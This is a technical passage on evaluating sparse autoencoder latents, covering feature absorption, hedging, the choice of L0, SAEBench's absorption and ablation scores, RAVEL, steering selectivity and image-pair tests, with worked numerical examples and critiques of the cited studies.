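One latent in layer 3 had an F1 of 0.81 for words starting with S but didn't fire on "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

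To test whether the model used that component, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other letters. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's S direction from that latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. For this word, the model's score for the correct first letter evidently depended on the part of the "short" latent that carried the S direction.

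A word counts as absorbed if the dense probe classifies it correctly, all the letter's main latents are inactive, and one other latent with a component along the probe's direction has a clearly dominant effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in SAEs that were wider or had a lower L0.

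These rates are probably underestimates, because they leave out words where the main latents fire weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

### Using sparse probes to find splits

A letter may have more than one main latent. In a layer 0 SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Increasing k from 1 to 2 raised the probe's F1 for this letter by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, no additional latent made much difference.

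Chanin and colleagues turned this into a rule that adds latents as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose the threshold after inspecting curves like these, and report that any value from 0.01 to 0.05 separates splits from other cases well.

The threshold also sets the minimum size of a split. If latents never fire on a negative example and together fire on a share $r$ of the positives, their F1 is $2r/(1+r)$. Raising F1 from 0.97 to 1 requires a latent that fires on another 6% of the positives. A latent for lowercase words easily does this, but one for the single word "short" doesn't. The rule therefore counts large pieces of a concept as splits and small ones as gaps, even though the same saving in sparsity can produce both.

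A second latent that merely cancels false positives can raise F1 by as much, so a rise alone doesn't prove a split.

### What 97.5% accuracy can hide

Karvonen and colleagues illustrate absorption with a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S. If it never fires on other words, its accuracy on a balanced test set is 97.5%.

A latent that missed 5% of S-words at random would have the same accuracy. The difference appears when the results are divided by word. Suppose the test contains 20 equally common S-words, and that the absorbed word is "short":

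| Misses | Recall on "short" | Recall on each of the other 19 words | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy if "short" makes up half of the S-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95% | 95% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| From absorption | 0% | 100% | 97.5% | 75% |

Someone who used the second latent to search for S-words would never find "short". Similarly, a latent for deceptive behaviour could miss one particular kind of deception, perhaps the kind the user most needs to detect.

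A larger k may not help. If the missing 5% consists of ten rare words, each with its own latent, the probe needs k = 11 to include the main latent and all ten others. The texts that activate a latent most strongly don't reveal the problem, because they only show where the latent fires.

Absorption is even harder to detect when labels apply to whole texts. A latent for French could fail to fire on several common French words but fire on many other tokens in the same passage, so its average activation would still identify the language. This may be one reason SAEs that differ greatly in absorption score so similarly on SAEBench's sparse probing tasks.

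### How to look for the missing cases

A researcher can search for systematic gaps as follows:

1. List the positive examples on which none of the concept's main latents fires, token by token if possible.
2. Set aside those that a dense probe also gets wrong, because the model may not represent the concept there.
3. Group the rest by word, topic or source. Absorption tends to leave a few groups with almost no detections, while random misses affect all groups similarly.
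4. For each remaining example, work out which active latents carry the dense probe's direction.
5. Set the leading latent to zero and see whether the model's answer changes.

The fourth step is simple bookkeeping. Let $u$ be the dense probe's weight vector, scaled to a length of 1, $h_i$ the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $e$ the part of the activation $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then

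$$x \cdot u = \sum_i h_i\,(d_i \cdot u) + b_D \cdot u + e \cdot u$$

where $b_D$ is the decoder bias. If one of the other latents makes a large contribution to the sum, it has probably absorbed the concept. If most of the total comes from $e \cdot u$, the SAE has lost the concept on this example, and no choice of latents will recover it in full. Both conclusions depend on how well $u$ matches the concept, since a dense probe can learn correlated cues.

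### SAEBench's absorption score

SAEBench uses a similar calculation to turn absorption into a score. Karvonen and colleagues train a dense probe for each first letter and find its main latents with the 0.03 rule, allowing up to ten. Call this set $M$. Then they look at each test word that the probe classifies correctly. If the main latents contribute less to the probe's direction than the whole activation does, $\sum_{i \in M} h_i\,(d_i \cdot u) < x \cdot u$, they calculate

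$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} h_i\,(d_i \cdot u)}{\sum_{i \in A} h_i\,(d_i \cdot u) + \sum_{i \in M} h_i\,(d_i \cdot u)}$$

Here $A$ is the set of absorbing latents, the latents outside $M$ with a positive contribution. Suppose $x \cdot u$ is 5, the main latent contributes 1.2, a latent for "short" contributes 2.4 and another latent contributes 0.4. The score is 2.8/4.0, or 0.7. Words that don't meet the condition score 0. SAEBench averages the scores over all words the probe classifies correctly and reports 1 minus the average, so that higher is better.

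This version counts partial absorption and works at every layer, because it doesn't require the model to change its answer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbing latents. The formula has optional limits for the minimum contribution, the minimum similarity to the probe and the maximum number of absorbing latents. SAEBench's settings switch off all three, so many tiny positive contributions from unrelated latents could add up to apparent absorption.

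### Narrow SAEs merge correlated concepts

Absorption requires a latent for the specific concept. If an SAE is too narrow to have one, a latent that should represent only a correlated concept also takes on part of the specific one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this separate problem to the reconstruction error.

Suppose an SAE has only one latent, 30% of inputs are mammals other than pigs, and 10% are pigs. If the latent's direction is exactly $m$, the SAE reconstructs the other mammals perfectly but misses $g$ on every pig, so the average squared error is 0.10. Now tilt the latent's encoder and decoder directions towards $g$ by an angle $\theta$. The average error becomes

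$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This reaches its minimum of 0.07 at about 17 degrees, so a latent that mixes "mammal" with a little "pig" reconstructs the data better than a pure "mammal" latent.

Hedging can happen even when neither concept includes the other. When two concepts tend to occur together and only one has a latent, that latent may take on a positive part of the other concept, although a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. When they tend to occur apart, the latent takes on a negative part, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

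To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of concepts that now had their own latents, their decoder directions should change more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, this change appeared at every width but was much larger at about 4,000 latents and below. In one case they added a single latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly in such links.

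How hedging affects a sparse probe depends on the labels. A hedged mammal latent still fires on all mammals, so its accuracy for "mammal" may not drop. When a latent mixes two concepts that merely correlate, it can also fire on the wrong one and cause false positives. But if the label covers both concepts, the mixed latent could score higher than a pure one.

### When L0 is wrong

An SAE with enough latents can still mix concepts if it uses too few of them at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from five features, with an average of two present in each input. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five, but one with an L0 of 1.8 learned to mix correlated features, even though it started from the correct solution.

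A repeat of the experiment used 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE with mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions had 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction at this L0 would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. Too low an L0 affected every latent, while too high an L0 also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

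Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions as a guide, because latents that contain parts of the same features have more similar directions. In their synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probes on over 100 tasks had their highest F1 near that L0.

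Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which may partly explain their low probing scores. However, the first-letter latents did best at lower values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their measure is better for ruling out bad values of L0 than for finding the best one. A single L0 may also not suit every latent, since in their data an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some and too low for others.

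The pattern of errors can help to distinguish these problems. In principle, we would expect the following:

| Problem | Errors of the best single latent | Effect of raising k |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Misses large subgroups | Accuracy jumps as the probe gains each piece |
| Absorption | Misses a few specific cases every time | Little gain, since each absorbing latent covers few cases |
| Hedging, or an L0 that is too low | Responds to correlated concepts, or too weakly alongside others | Gradual gain, as other latents cancel the unwanted part |

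### Do good detectors have the right directions?

A sparse probe tests detection, which is whether a latent fires on the right inputs. Recovery is whether the latent's decoder direction matches the direction the model uses. Absorption can produce a latent that has one without the other. In the earlier example with 5% pigs and 20% other mammals, the mammal latent after full absorption has exactly the right direction but misses a fifth of mammals, so its F1 is 0.89. The pig latent detects pigs perfectly, but its direction is a mixture of "pig" and "mammal", with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the pig direction.

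Measuring recovery requires knowing the true features, as in *SynthSAEBench*. Its standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about two thirds of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. To measure recovery, the benchmark pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize the average cosine similarity, and reports that average. To measure detection, it calculates each latent's F1 for the feature whose direction the latent matches best.

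Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 of the five types tested and also scored best on recovery, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. In comparisons of whole SAEs, detection and recovery therefore ranked the same type first, while reconstruction was misleading. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain whatever remains of the activation, improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

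The hierarchies in the synthetic data may favour Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed for hierarchical data. But Matryoshka SAEs also have the least absorption in SAEBench, which uses a real language model, so the synthetic set-up is probably not the only reason for their lead.

Chanin used the same synthetic features to check benchmarks against known answers. Some probing labels combine several features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to separate features for its capital and lowercase forms. Across all tests in this audit, including those on real models, the 113-dataset version of sparse probing was the most reliable metric, though even it did not reliably separate variants of one SAE design.

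### Width and Matryoshka SAEs

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but adds specific latents that can absorb more general ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsened for every type of SAE as the width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. A higher L0 reduced absorption.

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include it. In the version without a sparsity penalty, the main part of the loss is

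$$\sum_m \beta_m\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\beta_m$ is the weight of that group, normally 1. Suppose the smallest group contains the mammal latent but not the pig latent. On a pig, the group can reconstruct $m$ and miss only $g$, for a squared error of 1. If the mammal latent stays silent, the error is 2. Absorption therefore makes the small group's reconstruction worse, and training discourages it.

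However, the small group is itself a narrow SAE, so hedging gets worse. Chanin and colleagues noticed that absorption subtracts part of the specific concept from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds part of it. In a synthetic example with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the small group made the two effects nearly cancel.

One experiment on Gemma-2-2B used Matryoshka SAEs with five groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs did better at sparse probing than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and still scored well on absorption. But no single set of weights can balance the two effects for every concept, because the best weight depends on how often each specific concept occurs with its general one.

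## Testing whether the selected latents carry only the concept

A latent can cover every case of a concept and still respond to something else. Suppose a probe has to distinguish nurses' biographies from professors' in a dataset with equal numbers of each, where 90% of the nurses and 45% of the professors are women. One latent fires on every woman's biography and no man's, so it tracks gender rather than profession. A probe that predicts "nurse" whenever this latent fires still classifies 90% of the nurses and 55% of the professors correctly, for an accuracy of 72.5%. That is about the average top-1 accuracy that Korznikov and colleagues report for trained BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

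The same probe's accuracy falls to 50% if women make up half of each profession. The researcher can't predict this drop from the original score, because a mediocre latent for nursing could also have scored 72.5%. To tell the two latents apart, the researcher needs a second label for the same texts.

### Trying the same latents on other concepts

The first remedy is a table with a row for each selected latent and a column for each concept that it might also carry. The texts should contain every combination of labels equally often, here female nurses, male nurses, female professors and male professors. The researcher keeps the selected latents, fits a new cut-off for each concept, and measures accuracy on held-out texts. Three invented latents might come out like this:

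| The latent fires on | Profession, original texts | Profession, balanced texts | Gender, balanced texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of nurses and 10% of professors, regardless of gender | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Every woman | 72.5% | 50% | 100% |
| Every female nurse | 95% | 75% | 75% |

The latent for female nurses has the highest accuracy on the original texts, so a researcher who looked only at those texts would choose it over the clean latent in the first row. On balanced texts, its accuracy drops to 75%, and it predicts gender equally well.

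When k is greater than 1, the researcher should also train a probe for each of the other concepts on all k latents together, because the difference between two latents' activations can predict gender even if neither latent does alone.

Balancing requires a lot of data. Only 10% of the nurses are men, so getting 1,000 biographies of male nurses takes about 10,000 biographies of nurses. Each additional binary concept doubles the number of combinations, and some may be rare. If so, a researcher can balance the target against one other concept at a time, starting with those most likely to correlate with it.

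A latent that responds to none of the other concepts in the table may still respond to concepts outside it. The nursing latent, for example, might respond to hospitals. The table also doesn't show the effect of changing the latent, which has to be tested with an intervention.

### Removing an unwanted signal

Karvonen and colleagues included several intervention tests in SAEBench. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing, and measures how far removing a few latents repairs it. For nurses and professors, it works as follows:

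1. Build a biased training set that contains only female nurses and male professors, and a balanced set with all four combinations.
2. Train a linear classifier for profession on the biased set. Gender predicts profession perfectly there, so the classifier relies partly on gender.
3. Train a second probe to predict gender, and rank the latents by the size of their contribution to its output.
4. Set the top $n$ latents to zero, and measure the first classifier's accuracy for profession on the balanced set.

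SAEBench does this for four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories, with sentiment as the unwanted signal in the product reviews. Setting latents to zero is called ablation. The test also adds back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so only the chosen latents change. If $L$ is the set of ablated latents, $h_i$ the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction, the classifier receives

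$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} h_i\,d_i$$

instead of the original activation $x$. The score compares the resulting improvement with the largest one that could reasonably be expected:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

All three accuracies are for profession on balanced texts. $A_{\text{ideal}}$ belongs to a probe trained directly on the wanted concept. If the biased classifier has an accuracy of 0.60 before the ablation and 0.75 after it, and the ideal probe reaches 0.95, the score is

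$$\frac{0.75 - 0.60}{0.95 - 0.60} = \frac{0.15}{0.35} \approx 0.43$$

The ablation closed 43% of the gap. The score can be below 1 because other latents still carry gender (a failure of completeness) or because the ablated latents also carry profession (a failure of isolation). If the ablation removes enough information about profession, accuracy falls and the score is negative.

A researcher can separate the causes by applying the gender probe and the ideal profession probe to the altered activations. If the gender probe still works, the set of latents is incomplete. If the profession probe gets worse, the set isn't isolated.

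Karvonen and colleagues chose ablation because it is a stricter test of completeness than amplifying latents. Strongly amplifying one or two latents may change a model's behaviour even when many others carry the same concept. Setting the same latents to zero leaves the concept in the others.

They used between 5 and 500 latents and focused on 20, few enough for a person to inspect by hand. The comparison between types of SAE gave similar results with 5 to 50 latents, but not with 500.

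SAEBench's sparse probes select latents by mean activation difference, but this test does not, so its score describes the SAE and not necessarily the latents in a particular sparse probe. To support a claim about those latents, a researcher would need to put them in $L$ directly.

### Comparing the damage to different classes

*Targeted probe perturbation* needs only one label per text, with several possible values, such as profession, whereas spurious correlation removal needs two. SAEBench trains a separate linear probe for each of five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and for each of five product categories. For each class, it then ablates the latents that contribute most to that class and remeasures the accuracy of all the probes.

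Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before any ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the ablation of the latents chosen for class $i$. The score is the average drop for the target class minus the average drop for the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Karvonen and colleagues print both differences with the opposite sign, $A_{i,j} - A_j$, which would make good scores negative. But they describe high scores as good, which matches the version above.

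An example with three classes might have these drops in accuracy:

| Latents ablated for | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Architect | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Dentist | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The drops on the diagonal average 0.25 and the others 0.03, so the score is 0.22.

A low score is harder to interpret. The score is 0.05 if the target probes lose 0.05 and the other probes lose nothing, but also if the target probes lose 0.35 and the others lose 0.30. In the first case, the latents are well isolated but hold little of what the probe uses. In the second, they hold a lot about every class. A paper should therefore report both averages as well as their difference.

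The classes are also all alternatives within one label, such as profession. The latents selected for accountant could carry gender as well, which would lower the score only if removing them damaged the probes for other professions.

In both tests, the ablation affects only a probe. The altered activation never goes through the rest of the language model, so Karvonen and colleagues can run the tests from stored activations in a few minutes per SAE. A good score is evidence that the latents hold the concept in a form that linear probes use, but the model itself might use other latents or ignore the concept altogether.

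### Changing one fact about an entity

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures the model's answers about entities that have several attributes. SAEBench's version includes cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel Prize winners, with their country of birth, field and gender. The aim is to change one attribute and keep the rest the same.

Suppose the target is the country of Paris. The test runs the SAE on the last token of "Paris" and the last token of "Tokyo", and copies some of Tokyo's latent activations to Paris:

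$$h'_i = m_i\,h_i(\text{Tokyo}) + (1 - m_i)\,h_i(\text{Paris})$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for a latent that the test copies and 0 for one that it leaves alone. The SAE's decoder turns the new values into an activation, and the model continues from that activation. A successful edit makes the model complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

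The *cause* score is the share of edits that change the target attribute as intended. The *isolation* score is the share of other attributes that stay the same. RAVEL's disentanglement score is their average, so a cause score of 0.6 and an isolation score of 0.9 give 0.75.

An edit that changes nothing has a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of about 1, so its disentanglement score is about 0.5. Replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo would also score about 0.5, because its cause score would be high and its isolation score low. The useful part of the scale therefore starts near 0.5. Its practical upper end in SAEBench is 0.87, the score of a supervised method that also learns new directions for the attributes.

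The values of $m_i$ are learned from 7,000 examples. Training rewards changing the target on half of them and leaving everything else unchanged on the other half. A high score therefore shows that some set of latents allows selective edits, but that set may not be small, and a sparse probe might select quite different latents. To test a probe's own latents, a researcher would set $m_i$ to 1 for those k latents and to 0 for all others.

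### Results for different autoencoders

| Test | What it changes | What it measures | Best L0 in SAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | Latents for an unwanted signal, set to zero | A biased classifier's accuracy on balanced texts | Moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Latents for one class, set to zero | Accuracy of the probes for all classes | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Latents copied from one entity to another | The model's answers about several attributes | Above 400 |

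In the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on all three tests, even though they were mediocre at reconstruction. They often lost this lead above an L0 of 200.

Karvonen and colleagues were surprised that targeted probe perturbation favored an L0 above 400, since researchers typically use values from 20 to 200. They suggest that a low L0 forces an SAE to combine several concepts in each active latent, which would fit the synthetic experiments in which too low an L0 mixed correlated features. This doesn't explain why spurious correlation removal, a conceptually similar test, doesn't also favor an L0 above 400. An SAE chosen for one of these tests may therefore do poorly on another.

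As the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, most types of SAE got worse at spurious correlation removal, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting or absorption caused the decline, since a wider SAE has more narrow latents for each broad concept. Twenty latents may then cover less of the unwanted signal.

A simpler explanation for the decline is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider SAE. To check this, they compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents at every number of ablated latents from 5 to 500, and most SAE types still did worse at the larger width. However, each comparison seems to have ablated the same number of latents in both SAEs. The results show that the decline also occurs when larger sets are ablated, but a test of the simpler explanation would ablate about the same share of each SAE, such as 20 latents in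 the narrow one and 80 in the wide one.

The account of this check is also inconsistent about ReLU SAEs. The main text says the decline persists in SAE types without Matryoshka's hierarchy, but the chart's caption says ReLU SAEs improved with width. ReLU SAEs still had the lowest scores, so improving with width doesn't imply good isolation.

Gemma Scope's SAEs did worse on both ablation tests as the number of latents increased from 16,000 to one million. These SAEs were trained differently from SAEBench's own, so the decline is less likely to be peculiar to SAEBench's SAEs. On Pythia-160M, which probably represents the concepts less clearly, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage in spurious correlation removal.

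### Intervention scores need controls too

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained Pythia-1B. Compared with SAEs trained on the finished model, these did much worse at spurious correlation removal, as one would hope, but better at targeted probe perturbation.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because the probes on the untrained model were less accurate from the start. But a less accurate probe has less accuracy to lose, which should lower the score, although its answers may also be easier to change. Another possible explanation is that latents in an untrained model often respond to single words. Ablating a latent for "dental" would lower the dentist probe's accuracy and hardly affect the accountant probe's, so the score would be good even though the model had learned nothing about dentists.

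Korznikov and colleagues ran RAVEL on their frozen baselines, the SAEs that keep some of their weights at or near random values. The scores for BatchTopK were approximately:

| SAE | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Up to 0.78, at an L0 of 320 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.63 at an L0 of 160 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57–0.62 |

Only the baseline with a soft-frozen decoder matches trained SAEs on this test, although Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as equivalent to them. The directions in a soft-frozen decoder can still move a long way towards useful ones. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5. Trained SAEs score about 0.23 above that, and SAEs with a fully frozen decoder score 0.07 to 0.12 above it, so training the decoder makes the gain about two to three times as large.

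Even a baseline SAE with random decoder directions allows somewhat selective edits, probably because training $m_i$ can pick a helpful combination from tens of thousands of latents. A RAVEL score of 0.6 is therefore not evidence that an SAE has learned separate directions for countries and languages. Most of these scores also come from single training runs, so small differences, including the soft-frozen decoder's lead, may be noise.

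### Four known concepts in one set of sentences

None of the tests so far compares the same latents as predictors and as controls across several unrelated concepts. Mueller and colleagues did this in December 2025. Their grammar generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four labels:

| Concept | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Voice | Active, passive |
| Tense | Present, past |
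| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | News, science, fantasy, other |

A typical sentence is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", which is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. By default, the concepts were independent. In other versions of the training data, sentences about science were more often positive, with correlations from 0.1 to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a latent that had merged science with positive sentiment would score worse on them.

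Mueller and colleagues trained four types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. These were ReLU, TopK, SpADE (which makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts) and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which train on the difference between the activations of two sentences. They also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

#### What the latents predict

For each value of each concept, they found the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with that value in training, then measured the same correlation on the test sentences. Supervised dense probes did much better than any single latent until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9, and then got sharply worse. SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, and SSAEs did so throughout, as their theory predicts. The public SAEs did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences,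 which suggests that special training data for a concept may be unnecessary if the general data is large enough.

They then summarised a table much like the one for nurses and professors. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of latent $i$ for predicting concept $j$. If we rescale each row to add up to 1, the disentanglement of latent $i$ is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij}\,\log R_{ij}$$

With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, $D_i$ is 1 for a latent that matters for only one concept, 0.5 for one that matters equally for two, and 0 for one that matters equally for all four. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, so it is high when only one latent matters for a concept.

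Every type of SAE had high disentanglement and low completeness. The low completeness is consistent with the sparse probe results, since most probes needed about 10 latents to approach a dense probe's performance. Probes on ReLU SAEs needed more, but Mueller and colleagues' own ReLU SAEs activated about half of their latents on a typical input, while the public SAEs activated less than 1%. The low completeness of the ReLU SAEs they trained is therefore weak evidence about ReLU SAEs in normal use.

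In the same comparison on Pythia-70M, selecting latents by L1-regularised regression worked better than selecting them by mean activation difference at small k, but the mean difference became better somewhere between k = 5 and k = 10. Gurnee and colleagues found the reverse for neurons, where the mean difference was better only at k = 1. The correlated training data may have made single latents with a large mean difference less reliable, but neither study tests this.

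#### What changing the latents does

Because most latents predicted only one concept, Mueller and colleagues expected that changing a latent would either affect its own concept or have little effect. To test this, they used a form of *steering*, setting the best latent for each value to five times its highest activation in training. They then ran the rest of the model and measured the effect at the last layer with probes for all four concepts.

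Let $S_{ij}$ be the size of the change in the log-odds of value $j$ after steering the latent for value $i$. Two ratios summarise the results:

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{S_{ii}}{\sum_{j} S_{ij}}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{S_{ii}}{\sum_{j} S_{ji}}$$

Both sums leave out $i$ itself and the other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. Selectivity is high if a latent has little effect on other concepts. Independence is high if the latents for other concepts have little effect on this one. A ratio of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the unintended effects together. These are the averages:

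| SAE | Correlation in training | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Independence, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

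Every average selectivity is below 1, so the unintended effects usually added up to more than the intended one. Individual side effects were smaller than the ratios may suggest, because each ratio compares the intended effect with the sum of the unintended ones. If that sum covers all values of the other three concepts, it has seven to nine terms, and a selectivity of 0.45 means that each unrelated value moved, on average, roughly a quarter to a third as much as the target. That is still far from selective control, though the best latents did much better, with one SSAE latent reaching 1.29.

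A higher correlation in training didn't consistently make steering less selective, so the correlation between science and positive sentiment can't be the main cause of unselective steering. A correlation of 1 could still visibly affect individual texts. Steered with a latent for science and given the opening "Once upon a time", Gemma-2-2B wrote about a girl with a genetic disorder when the SAE had trained on uncorrelated data, and about "a brave little girl" with a heart condition when the data was fully correlated. "Brave" may reflect the positive sentiment that the SAE had merged with science, but a single example can't establish this.

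Mueller and colleagues also found almost no interaction between latents. Suppose that steering the science latent raises the log-odds of science by 2.0 and of positive sentiment by 0.5, and that steering the sentiment latent raises them by 0.3 and 1.5. If the latents don't interact, steering both should raise science by 2.3 and positive sentiment by 2.0. The measured effects were almost perfectly additive, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every case. Steering one latent therefore has side effects on the other concept, but they are about the same whether or not the other latent is steered too.

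Another possible explanation is that the latent that best predicts a concept is the wrong one to steer. Earlier work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that the latents that detect a concept in the input hardly overlap with those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with latents chosen for their estimated effect on the final probes. The intended effects became larger, but selectivity was generally slightly lower. This is unsurprising, because the latents were chosen for a large effect on the target, without any penalty for effects on other concepts.

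The measurements depend on the final probes. On ordinary sentences, each probe was accurate for its own concept and at chance for the others, so the probes don't simply confuse the concepts. But an activation of five times the training maximum is far outside the range they were trained on, so some of the apparent side effects could be probe errors. Repeating the selectivity measurements at lower strengths, with people or a separate classifier judging the generated text, would help show whether they are.

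### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

In a study of vision models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) changed the input instead of the latents. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on image representations from CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute that people had labelled in the images, such as a striped belly on a bird, they looked for up to three latents that together fired on the images with that attribute. They added latents one at a time, choosing each to cover images that the earlier ones had missed.

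They then used an image generator to create pairs of images that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changes, for example from a solid to a striped belly. In another 2,534 pairs, an object disappears from a scene. For the birds, the score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any latent for the new attribute is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the old attribute. If the latents for "striped" switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. If the latents for "solid" switch off in 50% and on in 5%, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.45, and the score is 1.0 out of a possible 2. For the disappearing objects, the score uses only $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, so the maximum is 1.

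An untrained SAE and random activations both scored close to zero. They did much better on the simple match between latents and labels, and the untrained SAE's match improved as it gained more latents, because with more latents it is more likely that some match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's match from the trained one's when they compare SAEs of different sizes.

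Even after this correction, a better match didn't always mean a better response to the edited images. For TopK SAEs on birds, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated on the bird images. On the scenes, the correlation was near zero when several latents could represent an object, and negative when only one could. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderately sized SAEs are the best compromise. Their largest SAE is the same size as the smallest in SAEBench, so the recommended sizes probably don't carry over to language models.

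TAPAScore also doesn't fully test whether a latent responds only to its own attribute. It measures whether the latent responds when that attribute changes, so a latent for striped bellies could also respond to yellow wings and still score perfectly. In a separate check, latents for unchanged attributes mostly stayed stable, which partly addresses this problem. A blind review also found faulty edits in about 10% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

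Minimal pairs are easier to make in text. A researcher could take biographies of nurses and change only the names and pronouns from female to male. A latent for nursing should keep nearly the same activation, while the latent from the opening example would switch off. If the researcher changed the profession and kept the gender, the nursing latent should switch off and the other should stay nearly the same.
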